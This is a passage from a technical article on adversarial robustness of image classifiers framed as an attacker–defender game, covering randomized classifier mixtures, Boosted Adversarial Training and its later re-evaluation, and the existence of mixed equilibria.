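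The equilibrium is fragile because the defender's margin is only 0.35 percentage points. The payoff also ignores unattacked images, on which the undefended CIFAR-10 models are more accurate (94.02% versus 87.72%). If more than about 5% of images were unattacked, the defender would do better using an undefended target against a defended surrogate, and this equilibrium would disappear.

On ImageNet, the attacker does best when his surrogate matches the target, and the defender does best when it doesn't, as in matching pennies. Without randomizing, an attacker who moves first can guarantee an error rate of at least 34.84%, and a defender who moves first can keep it to at most 36.41%. In the mixed equilibrium, the error rate is 36.07%, and the defender uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time.

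Fenaux and colleagues use this difference to measure how much a defender loses by being transparent. A defender who announces whether her model is defended becomes a Stackelberg leader, and in their setup she can commit only to a pure strategy. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, she loses 0.34 percentage points by announcing. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, she loses something in 11 of 18 games, but never more than 1.04 points. She loses because she reveals which model she picked. If she could announce the probabilities and keep the draw secret, she would lose nothing, because the mixed equilibrium has the same value in either order of play.

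The attacker can also choose among all nine attacks. On CIFAR-10, this larger game still has a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker uses VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate and the defender uses a defended model, although five of the nine attacks give mixed equilibria when considered separately. Undefended targets misclassify only 29.82% of images under the same attack, compared with 98.43% under LGV with an undefended surrogate. On ImageNet, the larger game has no pure equilibrium, and the defender should use an undefended model 11.73% of the time.

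## Whether choosing a classifier at random helps

In the ImageNet game, the defender did best by choosing at random between two kinds of model. Pinot and colleagues prove a more general result for their game, where attacks carry a penalty. For any deterministic classifier, the defender can lower her penalized risk by sometimes using a second classifier instead.

### The mixture theorem

A mixture of two classifiers h₁ and h₂ with weight α classifies each input using h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. The attacker knows both classifiers and the weight, but must choose his perturbation before the classifier is drawn. His payoff for an input is the probability that the mixture mislabels it, minus the penalty if he perturbs it.

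Let φ be the attacker's best response to h₁ under the mass penalty, and let h₂ be the defender's best response to φ. Theorem 2 of Pinot and colleagues states that if

max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1,

then the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than h₁, even after the attacker has adapted to the mixture. With λ = 0.5, any weight on h₁ above one half is enough. With λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.9, the weight has to exceed 0.9.

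To see why this works, compare the attacker's best payoff on each kind of input.

| Input | Against h₁ alone | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ mislabels it | 1 | α if h₂ labels it correctly, otherwise 1 |
| in an attackable strip of h₁ | 1 − λ | at most 1 − λ |
| h₁ labels it correctly, out of reach | 0 | 1 − α if h₂ mislabels it, otherwise 0 |

The last column is correct because of the condition on the weight α. Since α is above 1 − λ, the attacker gains less than the penalty λ by moving an input to raise its error probability from α to 1, or from 0 to 1 − α, so he leaves it in place. Since α is also above λ, an unmoved input in a strip that h₂ mislabels gives him 1 − α, which is less than the 1 − λ he got before.

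The defender gains in the strips, where h₂ swaps h₁'s labels and so correctly labels every input that h₁ mislabels. The attacker's payoff on each of these inputs falls from 1 to α. Outside the strips, φ changes nothing, so h₂ differs from h₁ only where swapping the label corrects at least as many inputs as it makes wrong. The penalized risk therefore falls by at least 1 − α times the share of inputs in the strips that h₁ mislabels.

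(The proof in the supplement to Pinot and colleagues' paper relabels only one of the two strips, but the argument above covers both.) Like Theorem 1, the result requires a strip that contains both classes. If the classes are far apart, or if one label is always the better guess, choosing a classifier at random does no better than using the best deterministic one.

Theorem 3 extends the result to the norm penalty with a stricter condition. The attacker can now move a nearby input into a relabelled region with almost no penalty, so the proof relabels only the part of a strip that is at least a distance δ from the inputs that are out of reach. The weight on h₁ must exceed both 1 − λδ and λ(ε − δ). With λ = ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the defender has to use h₁ more than 87.5% of the time.

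### The mixture in the two-Gaussian example

Pinot and colleagues don't calculate the size of the gain, but it is easy to calculate in the two-Gaussian example. Let λ = 0.5, and suppose the defender uses the threshold at 0 with probability 0.75 and the classifier with both strips relabelled with probability 0.25. The table gives the attacker's best payoff on class +1 inputs. Class −1 is the mirror image.

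| Position | Share of class +1 | Error probability if he leaves it | Best payoff with the penalty | Best payoff without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 6.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 9.2% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 19.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| above 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the attacker gains nothing by moving any input. For an input at 0.3, for example, the mixture errs a quarter of the time. Moving the input past 0 raises the error rate to three quarters, but the penalty exactly cancels this gain. The mixture's penalized risk is 0.173, lower than the 0.234 of the threshold alone, which is the best deterministic classifier.

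Without a penalty, the mixture has a worst-case risk of 0.319, compared with 0.309 for the threshold, because the attacker can now exploit inputs between 0.5 and 1, which were safe when the defender always used the threshold. No mixture can get below 0.309, because every classifier has at least that error rate under the full shift.

The benefit of mixing these two classifiers also shrinks as attacks get cheaper.

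| Attack cost λ | Best weight on the threshold | Penalized risk, threshold alone | Penalized risk, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.234 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.294 | 0.269 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.307 | 0.305 |

These figures assume that the two classifiers give opposite labels to the point 0. Pinot and colleagues count a score of zero as an error for both classes, which would let the attacker fool both classifiers at once by moving inputs exactly to 0. With λ = 0.5, the mixture's penalized risk would then be 0.211, still below 0.234, and its worst-case risk without a penalty would be 0.356.

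The theorem applies when the attacker is penalized for attacking. It gives no guarantee about accuracy under attack as researchers usually measure it, which is by counting errors without subtracting a penalty.

### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues nevertheless based a practical defence on the theorem and tested it by ordinary accuracy. Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) has three steps:

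1. Train a first network with adversarial training.
2. Attack the training images with perturbations designed against this network, and train a second network on the results in the ordinary way.
3. For each new image, pick one of the two networks at random, with weights chosen by trying several values.

In the main experiments, the first network had a weight of 0.8 in the mixture. The table compares the mixture with a single adversarially trained network of the same type. The PGD attack had a maximum-norm budget of 0.031, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had a Euclidean budget of 0.8.

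| Data | Defence | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | mixture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | mixture | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The 13-point improvement on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the choice of baseline. According to the supplement, the first network in this mixture had an accuracy of 0.46 under PGD by itself, so the second network added 9 points. When the mixture started from the network with an accuracy of 0.42, it reached 0.52.

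Pinot and colleagues write that Theorem 2 ensures the mixture performs at least as well as the classifier it starts from. That doesn't follow for these tests, because neither column of attacked accuracy includes a penalty. The theorem also assumes two classes and exact best responses, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes and both networks were trained approximately.

A simple bound shows that the measured accuracy of 0.55 was too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume that an attacker can fool the second network, which has no defence of its own, on every image. Suppose the attacker targets only one network at a time. On the 46% of images where the first network withstands attack, he fools the second, which leaves an accuracy of at most 0.8. On the other 54% he fools the first, which leaves at most 0.2. The mixture's accuracy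 is then at most 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.476, so the attack in the original tests must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

### The re-evaluation

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the reason was the original attack, which was designed to find a perturbation that raised the average loss of the two networks. Such a perturbation can fail against both networks even when the attacker could have fooled either one separately. They proved that this can happen with linear classifiers, built an attack that avoids the problem, and tested it on BAT mixtures they had trained themselves.

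The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest.

| Data and network | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, original type of attack | Mixture, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
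| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

In every row, the mixture is 11 to 15 points more accurate than the single network under the old attack but less accurate under the new one. The comparison is not quite even, because the single networks faced ordinary PGD. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the weights and found that accuracy under the new attack was always highest with all the weight on the first network, so the defender would do better to drop the second. They report in their 2023 paper that Zhang and colleagues independently broke the defence.

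Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same problem beyond BAT when they tested a random choice among three networks from DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations designed against the others, but had almost no accuracy on perturbations designed against itself. The mixture's accuracy was 43.4% under the old attack and 14.9% under the new one.

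### When mixing two classifiers lowers the worst-case risk

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper gives an exact condition for mixtures of two classifiers when attacks carry no penalty. Let η₁ and η₂ be the classifiers' worst-case risks, and let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Mixing helps if and only if

s > |η₁ − η₂|.

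The best weights are then one half each, and the risk is (η₁ + η₂ − s)/2. A coin toss halves the error on the inputs counted in s, but it also makes the defender use the worse classifier half the time. If the condition fails, she should always use the better one.

In the two-Gaussian example, the threshold has a worst-case risk of 0.309 and the relabelled classifier has 0.500, a difference of 0.191. Only inputs that lie in the two strips and are labelled correctly by the threshold count towards s, because the attacker can push the other inputs in the strips to places where both classifiers err. This makes s 0.150, which is less than 0.191, so no weight helps. In the three-point problem of Meunier and colleagues, the left and right classifiers both have a risk of 1, and s is 1/2 because of the mass at 0. The condition therefore holds, and the formula gives the 75% found earlier.

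It follows that a mixture of two classifiers can never have less than half the risk of the worse one, unless the better one alone already does. BAT's second network has a risk of 1, so the mixture could reach an accuracy of at most 50%, and only with equal weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a weight such as 0.9 can never be the only best choice, although earlier searches had seemed to find such a weight.

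A mixture therefore helps only if both networks are about equally robust and fail on different perturbations. The second requirement is hard to meet, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a new training method, BARRE, to meet these requirements. They report that its mixtures are about as robust as adversarially trained networks and as MRBoost, a deterministic ensemble. MRBoost needs about four times the computation of a single network because it runs every member on each input, whereas a random mixture runs only one. Randomizing therefore saves computation compared with MRBoost, but Dbouk and Shanbhag do not claim that it beats the best deterministic classifier.

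### A deterministic classifier that does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, study when a randomized ensemble beats every deterministic classifier in the set it draws from, and whether a deterministic classifier outside that set could do as well. With two classes and no attack penalty, such a classifier always exists.

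Let p(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier answers +1 at x. For each cut-off t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers +1 exactly where p(x) is above t. Suppose the lowest value of p the attacker can reach from a class +1 input is 0.25. The randomized classifier then errs with probability 0.75 at that point, and so do the 75% of deterministic classifiers with cut-offs of 0.25 or more. The same reasoning works for class −1. The worst-case risk of the randomized classifier is therefore the average of the worst-case risks over all cut-offs, so at least one of the deterministic classifiers does at least as well as the randomized one.

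For the mixture in the two-Gaussian example, the cut-offs produce only three different classifiers.

| Cut-off | Deterministic classifier | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | threshold at −0.5 | 0.329 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | threshold at 0 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 to 1 | threshold at 0.5 | 0.329 |

Weighting these by the length of each interval gives 0.319 again. The defender can do better by always using the middle one.

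In the three-point problem, the coin toss between the left and right classifiers corresponds to two deterministic classifiers. One answers −1 in the middle and +1 on both sides, and the attacker can make it fail on everything. The other answers −1 everywhere and fails on half. Their failure rates average 75%, the same as the coin toss's. The coin toss therefore does better than either the left or the right classifier, but worse than the one that always answers −1.

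The small drawing that Pinot and colleagues use to argue for randomizing has the same limitation. It shows a handful of points on which an attack succeeds 8 times against the Bayes classifier, 7 times after adversarial training and 6.5 times on average against a mixture. The drawing leaves out the attack penalty, so some other deterministic classifier must do at least as well as the mixture.

The argument about cut-offs fails when attacks carry a penalty. An attacker facing a deterministic classifier knows whether a perturbation will succeed, so he incurs the penalty only when it will. Against a mixture, he must choose the perturbation before the classifier is drawn, so he sometimes incurs the penalty for an attack that fails. In the two-Gaussian example with λ = 0.5, the three thresholds have an average penalized risk of 0.246, while the mixture has 0.173. Theorem 2 can therefore hold even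 though randomizing is unnecessary for two classes when attacks carry no penalty.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe which deterministic classifiers can replace randomized ensembles and classifiers that add noise to their inputs or parameters. Such a replacement might be hard to train or slow to run, so a defender with a limited set of networks can still have a reason to randomize.

### More than two classes

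With three or more classes, a single probability p(x) no longer describes the classifier's answer, and the argument about cut-offs fails. In the triangle example, randomizing lowered the worst-case risk from 2/3 to 1/2. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study this case for discrete data and conclude that randomizing can be crucial.

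Randomizing can help only to a limited extent, however. A randomized classifier can be replaced with a deterministic one that always gives its most probable answer. Wherever the deterministic classifier errs, the randomized one gives the correct label with probability at most one half, so it errs there at least half of the time. The deterministic classifier's worst-case risk is therefore at most twice as high, whatever the number of classes. If the adversary faces no penalty for attacking, randomizing can at best halve the error rate. This bound is guaranteed only if the defender's deterministic options include the replacement.

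*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs. The deterministic version takes a majority vote over random draws, and its loss under attack stays close to the original's. The method also applies to procedures that certify a safe distance around an input.

### When a mixed equilibrium exists

Pinot and colleagues left open whether their game has an equilibrium when both players can randomize. Meunier and colleagues answered most of this question for the game without a penalty. In their version, the defender draws a classifier from a given family, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and the attacker may use splitting attacks. There can be any number of classes. The theorem requires a loss that:

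- is never negative and never exceeds some fixed bound;
- is measurable, and cannot jump upwards when the input moves away from a point by an arbitrarily small amount (upper semicontinuity).

The error rate meets these conditions if the scores are continuous and a score of zero counts as an error. Under these assumptions, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, and the attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender may not have one, but she can get arbitrarily close to the game's value, so for every δ above 0 there is an approximate mixed equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than δ by changing strategy.

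An exact mixed equilibrium exists if the defender also has an optimal strategy. She always has one when she chooses from a finite list of classifiers. For infinite families, Meunier and colleagues prove that she has one if the set of parameters is compact and the loss cannot jump upwards in the limit as the parameters approach a given value. The error rate can violate the second condition. For example, a sequence of networks might correctly give a class +1 input smaller and smaller positive scores, while the limiting network gives it a score of zero, which counts as an error.

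Their theorem has no attack penalty, but the earlier argument about transport plans, which gave a pure equilibrium for convex losses, extends the theorem to games with a penalty. The error rate is not convex in the classifier's parameters, but it is linear in the defender's probability distribution over classifiers, which is enough for the argument. The game therefore has approximate mixed equilibria under either of the penalties of Pinot and colleagues too, although Theorem 1 rules out pure ones.

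These results don't show how much the defender gains by randomizing. She gains nothing when there are two classes, attacks carry no penalty and she can use any classifier, because Pydi and Jog's equilibrium gives her an optimal deterministic choice. She may gain something if she must choose from a restricted family of classifiers. Meunier and colleagues drew 10 random linear classifiers for a problem in the plane where one class lies between two clusters of the other. The best mixture of these classifiers had a lower worst-case risk than the best single one once the budget exceeded 2.

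Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, attacking the current mixture at each step and adjusting its weights during training. Accuracy under attack was a little over one percentage point higher than with standard adversarial training, with no loss on clean images. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long. They caution that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions. Their tests predate the 2022 re-evaluation, which found errors much larger than one point in the measured accuracy of other mixtures.
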